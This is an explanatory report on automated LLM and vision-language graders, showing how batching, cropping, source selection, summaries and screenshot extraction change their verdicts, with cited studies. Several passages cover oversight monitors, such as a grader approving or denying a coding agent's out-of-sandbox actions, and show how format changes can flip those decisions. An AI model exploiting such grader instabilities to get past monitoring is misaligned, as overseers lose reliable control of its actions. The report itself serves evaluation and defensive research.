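# How the format in which evidence is shown changes an automated grader's verdict

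## What an automated grader is and what it is shown

An automated grader is a language model, or a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, that gives a verdict on a piece of work. The work, called an "item" here, may be an exam answer, a social-media comment, an image or a task that an AI agent has carried out. The verdict may be a score, a label, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers. Developers use graders where there is too much material for people to check by hand, so graders are a common tool of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. A grader's verdict depends on the item and on how the evidence about it is presented to the model, including the order, the size and what appears next to it.

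*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example from a school science test. Students were asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. The reference answer, an acceptable answer given to the grader for comparison, places the optimum condition within the range. One student wrote: "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The human grade was "correct". Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters, also graded the answer "correct" when it was shown alone, with a probability of 0.97. When the answer was shown in three random batches, each with 24 other students' answers, the verdicts were "partially correct" (probability 1.00), "partially correct" (0.85) and "correct" (1.00).

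The student's words, the reference answer and the marking scale were the same every time, and the prompt stated that each answer is graded on its own. Within a batch, neither renaming the labels in front of the answers nor rewording the instruction changed the verdict. A pipeline that ran only the first of those batches would have stored a wrong grade to which the model gave a probability of 1.00, so checking the model's confidence would not have revealed the error.

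### What a call contains and what it costs

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a grader with the formula E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the item, C is the context around it, P is the model and E is the verdict. The sign ⊕ stands for how the item and the context are combined, for instance whether the item comes before, after or in the middle of the rest of the prompt.

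In most pipelines C has three parts, and the prompt for the science answers contains all of them. The instructions set the task, which is to grade short answers to science questions, and the form of the reply, which is one digit per answer in a format that software can read. The criteria set the standard for each grade. An answer gets 0 if it contradicts the reference or misses the topic, 1 if it has part of the content, and 2 if it conveys the content in any wording. The evidence is everything else the verdict depends on, which here is the question and the reference answer. Other tasks need evidence such as an article, a retrieved passage or a set of screenshots.

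Providers charge for all of this by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Every call repeats the instructions and criteria. If these take S tokens and each item takes L, a call with one item uses S + L input tokens, while a batch of k items uses S/k + L per item. With 400 tokens of shared text and 60 per answer (invented but ordinary figures), an answer graded alone uses 460 tokens, and an answer in a batch of 25 uses 76. This creates a clear financial incentive to batch, though discounts for repeated text narrow the gap.

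Images cost more than most text. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models divide an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and count each square as one token, so an image uses ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ tokens, with both quotients rounded up. A 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot uses 2,691 tokens on the newer models. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* uses a similar method with larger squares and a multiplier, and gives 1,229 tokens, or about half a cent, for a 1024 by 1024 pixel image.

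Screenshots become expensive when the item being graded is a trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and the screens or outputs it received. Fifty full-size screenshots make about 135,000 tokens. At the $4 per million tokens that Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5.5, that is 54 cents per verdict, or $5,400 for ten thousand verdicts, before any text is included. Expenses of this kind are already noticeable in oversight budgets. OpenAI reports that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

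### Single items, pairs and rubrics

In single-item scoring, the grader receives one item and scores it on a scale. Gu and colleagues list scales from 1–3 up to 0–100, and the smallest scale is yes or no. Evaluations use single-item scoring to mark benchmark answers right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the score can serve as the reward, which is the number a model is trained to increase.

Monitoring relies heavily on this form because a monitor usually judges one action with no alternative to compare it to. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a grader at OpenAI. It approves or denies actions that a coding agent wants to take outside its sandbox, the closed area where the agent may work freely. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the grader, which approved 713 and denied 7. After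 four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places a similar model-based reviewer between probes of a model's internal activity, which take little compute, and an investigating agent, which takes more. With so few denials, small instabilities in the grader matter. If a new prompt format flipped just 1% of the 720 verdicts, it would change about seven decisions, as many as the grader denied in total.

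Pairwise comparison gives the grader two answers and asks which is better. Some versions allow a tie, and some split the tie into "both good" and "both bad". Gu and colleagues cite findings that graders agree with people more closely when comparing pairs than when giving scores, which makes the method attractive as a way to rank systems whose outputs have no single right form. *DeepSurvey* (2026), for example, uses the verdicts A, B and tie to evaluate machine-written literature surveys. Such preferences can also be used to train a reward model to score the preferred answer higher. The drawback is that every verdict needs two answers in the prompt, and comparing each of ten answers with every other takes 45 comparisons.

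In rubric grading, the grader gives a verdict on each criterion and the pipeline adds the verdicts up. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric for a prompt x as a set of criteria, R(x) = {c₁, …, c_K}, each covering one aspect such as correctness, completeness or safety. This method suits exam marking well. *BLUEX v2* (2026), for example, applies yes-or-no criteria to open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. A monitor that checks an action against each clause of a security policy also counts as a rubric grader.

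Grading with rubrics gets expensive during training, because the grader has to run on every new batch of answers the model produces. A small run still costs little. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 of grading for 50 training steps on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 criteria each. The choice of grader matters more in larger runs. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter generative grader with a probe (a small classifier) on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger grader needed 10.7 times as much grading time, and the model trained on its verdicts ended with a slightly lower rubric score (0.594 against 0.643).

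### Presentation change and information loss

A presentation change, such as moving the student's sentence from fourteenth to eighth in a batch, alters how the evidence appears but keeps every fact the verdict needs. Information loss removes a fact the verdict depends on. For example, if a length limit cut the sentence after "His optimum condition is in", no grader could recover the rest from its input.

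Presentation changes and information loss need different remedies. When a change in presentation alters a verdict, the fault lies in the grader or its prompt, and a better model, a fixed format or averaging several calls may help. The only remedy for information loss is to restore the missing material. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two for this reason in their study of vision-language graders, *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*. They delete some early visual evidence from the record of a successful run and count the result as evidence removal, even though the run still ends in success.

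Whether an edit loses information depends on the question. Cropping a screenshot of an online order to keep the total but not the delivery address is a presentation change if the grader is checking the price, but information loss if it is checking the address. Information can also be lost without anyone choosing to remove it. Claude models on Anthropic's standard tier shrink a screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels to 1456 by 819 before processing it, and Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible. The grader may therefore be unable to read small print that the sender can still see.

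### Two demands on a grader

A grader should keep its verdict when only the presentation changes and change it when the facts change. Zhang and colleagues write the first requirement as ŷ ⊥ φ | s, meaning that the verdict ŷ should be statistically independent of the presentation φ, given what happened (s). For the second, they require the grader to pass a successful run and fail a matched run whose outcome they have altered.

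A stability test needs no labels or altered runs, but a useless grader can pass it. Reordering the frames, cropping the images or rewriting the prompt never changes the verdict of a grader that always answers "fail". If 95 of 100 runs did fail, that grader is also right 95% of the time. It is still useless, because its output would be the same if every run had succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues found a grader close to this one when they showed ten models recordings of an agent in a simple grid world, either as one storyboard image or as separate images. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, gave the same verdict in both formats every time, but it accepted only 6% of the successful runs in each format, or one in 18. The older GPT-4o gave matching verdicts in just 71% of the comparisons, yet it accepted 28% of the successful runs in the storyboard format and 78% with separate images. GPT-5.4 was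 far more consistent than GPT-4o, but it was the worse grader. The sample is small, and the model alone does not explain the low acceptance rate, since GPT-5.4 accepted 75% of successful runs in a separate test with a different protocol.

### The basic measures

The flip rate is the share of items whose pass-or-fail decision differs between two formats. Xie and Alanwar twice divided the same 2,000 science answers into random batches of 25, and Qwen3-4B's decisions differed between the two divisions for 12.9% of the answers (about 258). They counted only changes between "correct" and anything lower, so a change from "partially correct" to "incorrect" was not a flip.

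Some of those flips would have happened anyway. The noise baseline is the flip rate from trivial changes, such as repeating the call or renaming the item labels. For this model and task, the trivial change with the largest effect flipped 4.7% of decisions, so the new batches account for about 8 percentage points beyond the noise. A flip rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a fragile grader flips many decisions even after trivial changes.

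Neither number shows which verdict was right. To find out, people have to label some of the items, and the simplest measure is the share on which the grader and the human agree. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, that share is 88.3%. Most of the disagreements were answers that the grader failed and the human passed, which made up 10.8% of all answers, while the reverse happened in only 0.9%. Agreement also depends on which humans the grader is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

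Raw agreement overstates how reliable a grader is when most items deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater answers "correct". A grader that always answers "fail" has a kappa of zero, however many items it gets right. In the legal benchmark, the grader passed 62.1% of answers and the humans passed 72.0%, so they would agree on 55% by chance, and kappa is about 0.74. The exam grader in *BLUEX v2* agreed with one human reviewer more often, on 89.5% of verdicts, but its kappa is lower, at 0.69, because chance agreement was higher. Two human reviewers reached a kappa of 0.82 on the same material, which is a fairer upper limit for the grader than 1.

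AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For Qwen3-4B on the science answers, AUROC was 0.796 with one answer per call and 0.805 in batches. By this measure, batching did not worsen the grader's ranking, although one decision in eight changed from one set of batches to another.

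The two results are compatible because a grader can be equally accurate in two formats while making errors on different items. Suppose it is wrong on 20 of 100 pass-or-fail decisions in each format. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but the number of decisions that flip can range from 0, if the same 20 items are wrong in both formats, to 40, if the errors don't overlap. Xie and Alanwar show that, for pass-or-fail decisions, the flip rate equals the sum of the two error rates minus twice the share of items graded wrongly in both formats. A new format can therefore pass an accuracy check on labeled data even if it changes many individual students' grades.

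All the common ways of making grading cheaper can change the verdict. A builder can send less material, crop the images, or mark the relevant part of an image instead of adding a close-up. A builder can also supply a reference answer, which may let a smaller model do the grading, or grade items in batches so that they share one set of instructions. Sending less material and cropping can remove facts needed for the verdict. Markers, reference answers and batches usually leave those facts in place but can still change the verdict.

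## Choosing which material the grader needs

The first decision in building a grading pipeline is which text to put in the prompt beside the answer being graded. A grader can spot some errors from the answer alone, such as two sentences that contradict each other. Other errors exist only in relation to the source, the material the answer had to respect, such as a retrieved passage, an article or an instruction.

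*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an error that a grader caught only when it received the source passages. Someone asked a question-answering system what it usually costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow it to determine the cost. The reply sounds careful, and a grader that received only the reply found no error in three runs. When the same grader also received the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500. Human annotators had marked the same contradiction.

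### Why a better grader cannot replace the source

If the three passages had said nothing about cost, the same reply would have been correct. A grader without the passages receives identical input in both cases, so it flags the reply with the same probability, p. It catches the error with probability p when the passages give a price, and it clears the correct reply with probability 1 − p when they do not. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty replies the grader flags and the share of correct replies it clears. Here it is (p + 1 − p)/2, which is 0.5 for any p, the same as guessing.

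The data-processing inequality is a general form of this argument from information theory. If the grader's input X comes from the source W, and the verdict V depends on W only through X, then I(W; V) ≤ I(W; X), where I measures how much information one variable gives about another. A more capable model can make better use of X, but its verdict cannot contain more information about W than X does.

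Background knowledge helps a little when a grader can't see the passages. Given typical building costs, a model may treat a reply of "cannot be determined" as probably wrong. But this relies on a guess about what the passages contain, and the same guess counts against correct replies when the passages don't give the cost.

The same reasoning shows how much of a source a builder can safely remove. Kumar and colleagues call a reduced source h(w) adequate if h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every answer y, where a(y, w) records whether y is acceptable given source w. Two sources may therefore be reduced to the same text only if every answer deserves the same verdict under both. A pipeline that selects material separately for each answer needs this to hold only for that answer, so its selections can be much smaller. For the reply about the second floor, the pipeline can drop a paragraph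 on choosing an architect but has to keep the price range.

### The source compared with a more expensive grader

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho used seven public datasets to measure the effect of showing the grader the source. The datasets cover answers based on retrieved passages, translation, news summaries, instruction following, question answering and dialogue, claim verification, and arithmetic. In the basic experiment, they ran the same model with the same prompt twice, once with the source and once without, and compared the verdicts with existing labels. The prompt listed the types of error to look for. Most runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the main comparison added Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus cost about 17 times as much as Gemini per input token and 10 times as much per output token.

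For answers based on retrieved passages, the measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged text that is wrong) and recall (the share of wrong text that the grader flags). Without the source, the best of the three graders, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.217. With the source, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model and the cheapest of the three, scored 0.336. On 1,100 claims from eleven claim-verification datasets, balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. On these claims, changing the grader changed balanced accuracy by about 0.02, while adding the source raised it by about 0.2.

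Graders without the source did not simply wave errors through. They often flagged far too much. On news summaries, Gemini found 93% of the faulty sentences without the article but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and found slightly fewer of the faulty ones. (A human-written reference summary beside the article undid most of this gain.)

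Showing the grader the source did not always help. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. In two sets of translations out of English, the share of errors the grader found was 7 to 11 percentage points lower with the original text than without it. The gain was largest where the evidence of an error lay outside the answer, as expected from the argument above.

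The authors wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs. They tested 81, of which 49 missed the threshold set in advance, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The broad contrasts between grading with and without the source mostly held, but information-theoretic quantities did not predict the benefit for individual items. The predictions sit in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so nobody else can yet confirm when they were written. Three graders are too few to show that every stronger model would score near chance without the source, and Anthropic has since released better models than Opus 4.8. The argument about identical inputs also applies to those models, but the size of the gap may differ.

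### What happens when a system acts on the reports

A false alarm does little harm if a person reads and dismisses it. But many systems return the grader's report to the model that wrote the answer, which then revises the answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 constraints on matters such as length, format and keywords. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported faults, the model that had written each response revised it, and a program counted how many constraints the new version met.

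The original responses met 84% of the constraints. After one round of revision based on reports from a grader without the source, they met 70%, whereas a plain instruction to revise, with no report, raised the figure to 87%. The models fixed slightly fewer constraints with the reports (90) than without them (98), and they broke far more constraints that they had already met (331, compared with 56). The grader had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as faults, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of edits elsewhere. Repeating the cycle on 300 of the responses lowered the share of constraints met from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

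This test was extreme because the source was the instruction, so the grader was judging a response without knowing what the user had asked for, which is rare in practice. In a more realistic follow-up, the grader saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if a developer had put them in a system prompt hidden from the grader. One round of revision still lowered the pass rate by 8 percentage points.

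The authors ran the same experiment on question answering and arithmetic:

| Report sent to the model | Instructions: constraints met | Questions: answers correct | Arithmetic: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| None, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| From a grader without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a grader with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
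| Perfect report from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On question answering, the grader saw the question and lacked only the supporting knowledge, as is common. Its reports made the answers worse, but no worse than a plain instruction to revise did, within the margin of error. On arithmetic, the plain instruction did by far the most damage. Only the instruction-following results therefore support the claim that a report from a grader without the source is worse than no report.

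Giving the grader the source did not guarantee useful reports. With Gemini as the grader, instructions improved only about a point more than when the model was just told to revise, and the arithmetic solutions got slightly worse. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, all three tasks improved, by 7, 16 and 6 points. A builder who plans to feed reports back automatically needs to check how many of the complaints are correct, as well as whether the grader has the right material. When the grader did not have the source, acting only on its most serious complaint reduced the harm from 10 points to 4.

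### How much of the source is enough

Long sources are expensive to send with every item, so Kumar and colleagues also tested a smaller selection, on 166 answers to questions about retrieved passages. For each claim in an answer, they kept only the three source sentences nearest to it, which reduced the source to 11% of its length. Gemini found 90.8% of the marked errors with the selection and 92.7% with the whole source.

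Giving the grader only the nearest sentences from the source, instead of the whole source, can make its input much shorter. For example, if the instructions take 400 tokens, the answer 60 and the full source 3,000 (invented figures), selecting 330 tokens of sentences cuts the input from 3,460 tokens to 790. Finding those sentences also takes some computation.

The 98% figure makes the selection look better than it is. When the grader received the source with the nearest sentences removed, it still found 87.0% of the errors, or 94% of the full-source figure, so recall hardly depended on having the right sentences. This is probably because a grader tends to flag claims it can't find support for, and flagging a faulty claim counts as a success whatever the reason for the flag.

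The formats differ more clearly in how many false alarms they cause. The grader raised 3.36 false alarms per error-free answer with the whole source and 3.73 with the selection. When the nearest sentences were missing, it raised nearly three times as many as with the whole source. The result did not match the authors' prediction that the selection would cause no more false alarms than the whole source. However, the difference of 0.37 comes from one run with 33 error-free answers, so it amounts to about a dozen extra false alarms in total.

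The recall figures are also weaker evidence because the grader describes errors in its own words, and another small model has to decide whether each complaint matches an error that the annotators marked. On a larger sample, giving the grader the source raised recall by 26 points under a lenient matching rule, but not under a strict rule based on quoted text. The F1 and balanced-accuracy results in the main comparison do not depend on this matching step and are more trustworthy. On this evidence, giving the grader a selection of about a tenth of the source is a promising way to check the claims in an answer, but a builder should judge it by its false alarms.

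### Facts that the answer left out

Selecting source material by its closeness to the claims in an answer is a poor way to find what the answer omitted. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the doctor's note does not record it. No claim in the note concerns allergies, so the patient's sentence is unlikely to be selected. The grader then receives extracts that agree with the note. It can use them to check the note's statements, but not to discover that the allergy is missing. Kumar and colleagues did not test for this, because the errors in their experiment were all passages that annotators had marked in an answer.

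Sending the whole source makes an omission detectable in principle, but graders often still miss it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI systems that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. They took notes that matched the transcript, then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered a fact in others. They gave eight grader designs the full transcript and measured how often each scored the flawed note below the intact version. The rates were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where guessing would give 0.5.

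Asking the grader to check for completeness helped little. When graders given that instruction returned a yes-or-no verdict, they flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. Repeating the call eight times and optimizing the wording did not make detection usable either. The graders ran without extended reasoning, and a model from another family did somewhat better on single notes, so the exact rates depend on the model and its settings.

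The grader detected more omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This helps because it replaces an open question about whether anything is missing with questions about particular facts. Fox and colleagues built a version with a separate check for each fact, which detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A version that did everything in one call detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions.

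*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) also starts from the source. It alters one designated fact in the source and measures how much less likely a fixed summary becomes. If the change makes no difference, the summary probably does not reflect the fact. Both methods require choosing facts from the source before looking at the answer. A pipeline that judges completeness can reuse the list of facts for many answers based on the same source, but it cannot replace the list with the source sentences nearest to each answer.

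### Irrelevant, wrong and incomplete material

A builder might send the grader extra material to avoid leaving something out. Kumar and colleagues found this fairly safe as long as the right document was included. Adding two, five or ten irrelevant documents to the true source lowered recall from 92.3% to 90.3%, 88.7% and 87.3%, respectively. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) similarly reports that most graders of harmful requests scored about the same with completely irrelevant context as without it.

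Length may matter more for small graders. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares graders on pairs of responses to long inputs. The small decision model Kev-4B fell from 78% accuracy on inputs of about 4,000 tokens to 44% on inputs of about 64,000, while GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length. The 44% is very uncertain because only nine of the longest items fit within Kev-4B's limit, but its accuracy had already dropped by about 20 points at 8,000 tokens. Shortening the source may therefore improve a small grader's verdicts, even if it only saves money with a strong one.

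Replacing the source with the wrong document did much more harm than adding irrelevant ones. Kumar and colleagues gave the grader a source of the same type and length that belonged to another answer. The grader then raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the correct one. Recall also rose, from 61% with no source to 76% with the wrong one, because the grader flagged more text and some of the extra flags landed on real errors. Measuring only recall would therefore have made the wrong document look helpful.

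In automated fact-checking, a search system chooses the evidence and may choose badly. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran the same models with and without retrieved evidence. The evidence raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points on claims checked against web pages, but lowered it by 24.4 points on social-media claims about climate checked against 394,000 scientific abstracts. Keyword search found only about 6% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results. Part of the drop occurred because the wording of the climate claims gives away some of the labels, which inflates a model's accuracy without evidence. Still, replacing the retrieved evidence with passages chosen by annotators improved accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the datasets.

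Incomplete material can also mislead a grader. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether graders notice that a newer document has replaced a cited one. With a correct record of replacements, the graders did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the record was missing entries, they caught markedly fewer replaced citations than when they had only the documents' texts, even though the record stated only that it listed no replacement. Labeling the record as unverified or incomplete brought three of the four graders most of the way back to their text-only results, including their false alarms. A pipeline that sends extracts could likewise tell the grader that they are extracts, although this experiment did not test that.

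Changing the format of the source made a smaller difference. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by half a point. That is a useful reduction in false alarms for a change that removes nothing from the source, though they had predicted a larger one.

### Summaries and staged evidence

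A summary shortens the source by rewriting it, so another model determines what to keep. Whether this works seems to depend on the question the grader has to answer.

*The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) found little or no loss from replacing documents with summaries. The graders rated a document's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, using either the full text or a summary of about 80 or 120 tokens. On the largest of three collections, GPT-4o's agreement with human ratings was 0.493 with full documents, 0.493 with the shorter summaries and 0.497 with the longer ones, measured by a weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more. The shorter summaries cut input on that collection by 42% and the cost of grading from $35.10 to $22.50. On a collection of shorter documents, they saved only 50 cents out of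 $9.50. These figures cover only the grading calls. A model also has to read each document in full to summarize it, so the approach saves the most money when several queries or graders reuse the same summary.

The result did not hold for a smaller model. On one collection, Llama-3.1-8B rated 54% of the full documents irrelevant, compared with 63% of the 120-token summaries and 30% of the 80-token ones. GPT-4o's individual ratings may also have changed, even though its agreement with people stayed the same.

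*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) reaches a less favorable conclusion about summaries of financial filings. Model-written summaries were fluent and plausible but changed the investment decisions that other models made from them. Some kept a fact but dropped the caveat or comparison needed to interpret it. Different summarizers also pushed decisions on the same filing in different directions, so a pipeline with one summarizer can inherit that model's bias. The study tested investment decisions rather than grading, but the same risk applies to a grader whose verdict depends on a caveat.

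The two studies are compatible because a short summary usually preserves what a document is about, which is most of what a grader needs to rate relevance, but can omit a qualification that decides whether a claim is true. Kumar and colleagues found that balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665 when the grader restated a source before judging summaries, even though it still had the original text and the restatements were largely faithful.

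Truncating text at a length limit is cruder than summarizing it. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that graders of code were less accurate on examples that had to be truncated to fit. Those examples are also longer, and perhaps harder, so truncation may not explain the whole gap. Truncation also does not always change a study's conclusions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reached the same conclusions after regrading 120 agent episodes without truncation.

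Another way to save is to start with a short text and send more only when the grader needs it. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check whether a cited paper supports a claim. GPT-5.4 first read the paper's abstract and chose "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information". The system searched the full text only after a "not enough information" verdict, then passed up to two passages to GPT-4 for a final verdict. GPT-5.4 settled 67% of the cases from the abstract alone. The system got 86.7% of the verdicts right, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4, the best grader that used only abstracts. The test set had only 91 items, so the improvement amounts to about four verdicts.

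The first grader in such a system has to flag when it lacks evidence, because a confident mistake never reaches the second stage. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" in 81% of the cases that called for it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 56%. But GPT-5.4 also gave that answer for a third of the claims that the abstract did support, which made it a worse grader than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when used alone. In the first stage, this excess caution leads to an extra search, while Claude's overconfidence would have left a wrong verdict in place.

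## Reducing a long agent trajectory to selected evidence

An agent's recorded work can run to hundreds of screenshots, and the fact that decides the verdict may appear in only a few. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) builds 1,373 grading tasks from recordings of people using desktop software, with a median length of 121 steps. In one task, the instruction is to make a logo containing a triangle, but the person in the 115-step recording draws a pentagon. The person then recolors and exports the logo as instructed, so the recording looks successful unless the grader checks the shape.

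At the rate for Claude models given earlier, 121 screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels use about 326,000 tokens. Builders can shorten the record in several ways, and each can hide a different kind of error:

| Evidence sent to the grader | What it saves | What the grader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every screenshot, shrunk or in groups | Tokens per image, or the need for one very long prompt | Small text after shrinking; links between distant steps after grouping |
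| Only the last screenshot | Nearly all the image tokens | Actions whose effects have left the screen |
| Selected steps | Most of the image tokens | Errors in the steps left out |
| One step at a time, with a verdict on each | The need for a long prompt, but few tokens overall | Requirements that depend on several screens |
| Text extracted from each screenshot | Image tokens whenever the pipeline reuses the text | Visual details that the extraction leaves out |
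| Tools to open screenshots on request | Images that the grader leaves closed | Evidence in those images |

### The last screenshot and step-by-step verdicts

Lù and colleagues designed their benchmark around small departures from an instruction. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded a workflow for each. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other. After review, 523 successes and 850 failures remained. Every recording shows a person competently completing some task, so a grader can't find the failures by looking for crashes or confusion.

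On these tasks, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B could not tell successes from failures when given only the instruction and the last screenshot. It accepted 41% of the successes and 43% of the failures. With the instruction and the log of actions but no images, its balanced accuracy was 57.7%, which is poor but better than guessing. The paired design puts the last screenshot at a disadvantage, because the two instructions may differ in a requirement that the person dealt with long before the end. One image may be enough when the whole result fits on one screen, as when the agent had to turn on a setting.

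A final screen that shows the requested result may omit something else the agent did. In a recording with Trello and Slack, the person completed the project update but posted it to an all-staff channel, which was wrong for the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 could open every screenshot and still accepted the recording, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

Judging each screenshot separately covers the whole record but splits up evidence that needs to be considered together. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps that share one fictional user's data. One task asks the agent to look up a food order, find the matching bank charge and receipt, and write down any price difference. A grader looking at any one screen alone can't tell whether the note is correct.

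Jang and colleagues found that a grader that evaluated each screenshot independently was more lenient than one that received the whole trajectory, and no better at separating good runs from bad ones. This is probably because each step can look reasonable even if the run as a whole leaves something out. They therefore gave their grader, GPT-5.4 Mini, whole trajectories, and it agreed with people on 89% of 128 runs, with a kappa of 0.77. All the runs came from Claude Opus 4.6 and were limited to 50 steps, so the figure may not hold for much longer records.

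### Extracting a list of evidence

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns screenshots into text before grading them. The benchmark tests whether a web agent's final answer rests on evidence from the pages it visited. It has 220 tasks in English and Korean, and for each one people listed the facts an agent would have to see on screen to justify an answer. For each run, the grader decides whether the agent failed the task, gave a plausible answer without seeing the required evidence, saw the evidence but claimed more than it supports, or gave a fully supported answer.

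The grading takes three steps:

1. A vision-language model transcribes the text in each screenshot and describes icons, badges, photos, colors and positions. The instructions forbid it to judge success or compare the screens with the agent's answer.
2. The grader receives this list as text, splits the agent's answer into claims, and links each claim and each required fact to entries in the list.
3. The grader checks whether the linked entries really support the claims and the required facts. It can overrule the second step, but it receives only the entries that the second step cited.

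Nam and colleagues illustrate the process with a user moving from finance to data analytics who asks for a beginner-friendly certificate on the course platform Coursera. The agent waited on the home page for two steps, then recommended a Google certificate and described its curriculum at length. The first step of the process recorded a card on the home page with the certificate's name. In the second, the grader linked the card to the claim that the certificate exists, but found nothing to support the claim that it suits beginners. The grader also accepted the course title as proof of what the course covers. Nam and colleagues corrected that link because the requirement called for a description or curriculum. The final label was a plausible answer without the required evidence.

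Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the six agents, seemed to complete 83% of the tasks, but checking the evidence showed that only 49% of its runs ended in a fully supported answer.

To test the input format, Nam and colleagues kept the grader (Qwen3-VL-235B) and the trajectories the same and changed only what the grader received. The figures show how often its label matched the human one:

| Input | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
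|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, shrunk | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Groups of eight screenshots, with text extracted earlier | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Groups of eight screenshots only | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Extracted evidence outperformed the other format by at least 17 percentage points at every trajectory length. The comparison used 126 trajectories, so if the three length groups are about equal in size, each trajectory accounts for more than two points within its group. The gap between the formats is far larger than that, but the difference between 89% and 97% is only about three trajectories.

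The result shows that a builder who can't send every screenshot at full size in one call may do much better by extracting evidence first. It does not show that text is better than clear images. Shrinking screenshots can make details unreadable, and splitting them into groups separates facts that the grader has to combine, so the raw formats may have lost information that the extraction kept. The task design may also have favored text, because the guidelines told annotators to list facts that a grader could verify from text extracted from the screenshots.

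Even with extraction, the first verdict takes a lot of compute, because a model has to read every screenshot and write out what it contains. Extraction saves compute later, when the pipeline checks more criteria, runs a new prompt or adds a second grader without processing the images again.

### When extraction drops the decisive detail

In one EVIDENT task, an agent recommended a piece of furniture on the marketplace Chairish and described its round tabletop and slim legs. The product photo showed both, and the human annotator labeled the answer fully supported. But the first step had not recorded those details, so the later steps had no evidence to confirm the claims. Nam and colleagues tried three models as graders, and all three gave the wrong label, so a majority vote would have been wrong too.

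The first step lost this information even though its prompt asked for the contents of product photos. A photo has many details, and an extractor that must ignore the agent's answer cannot tell which ones the answer will mention. This rule stops the extractor from inventing convenient evidence but also makes it more likely to omit useful evidence. A pipeline could reopen the original screenshot when nothing in the list supports a claim about appearance, though Nam and colleagues did not test this.

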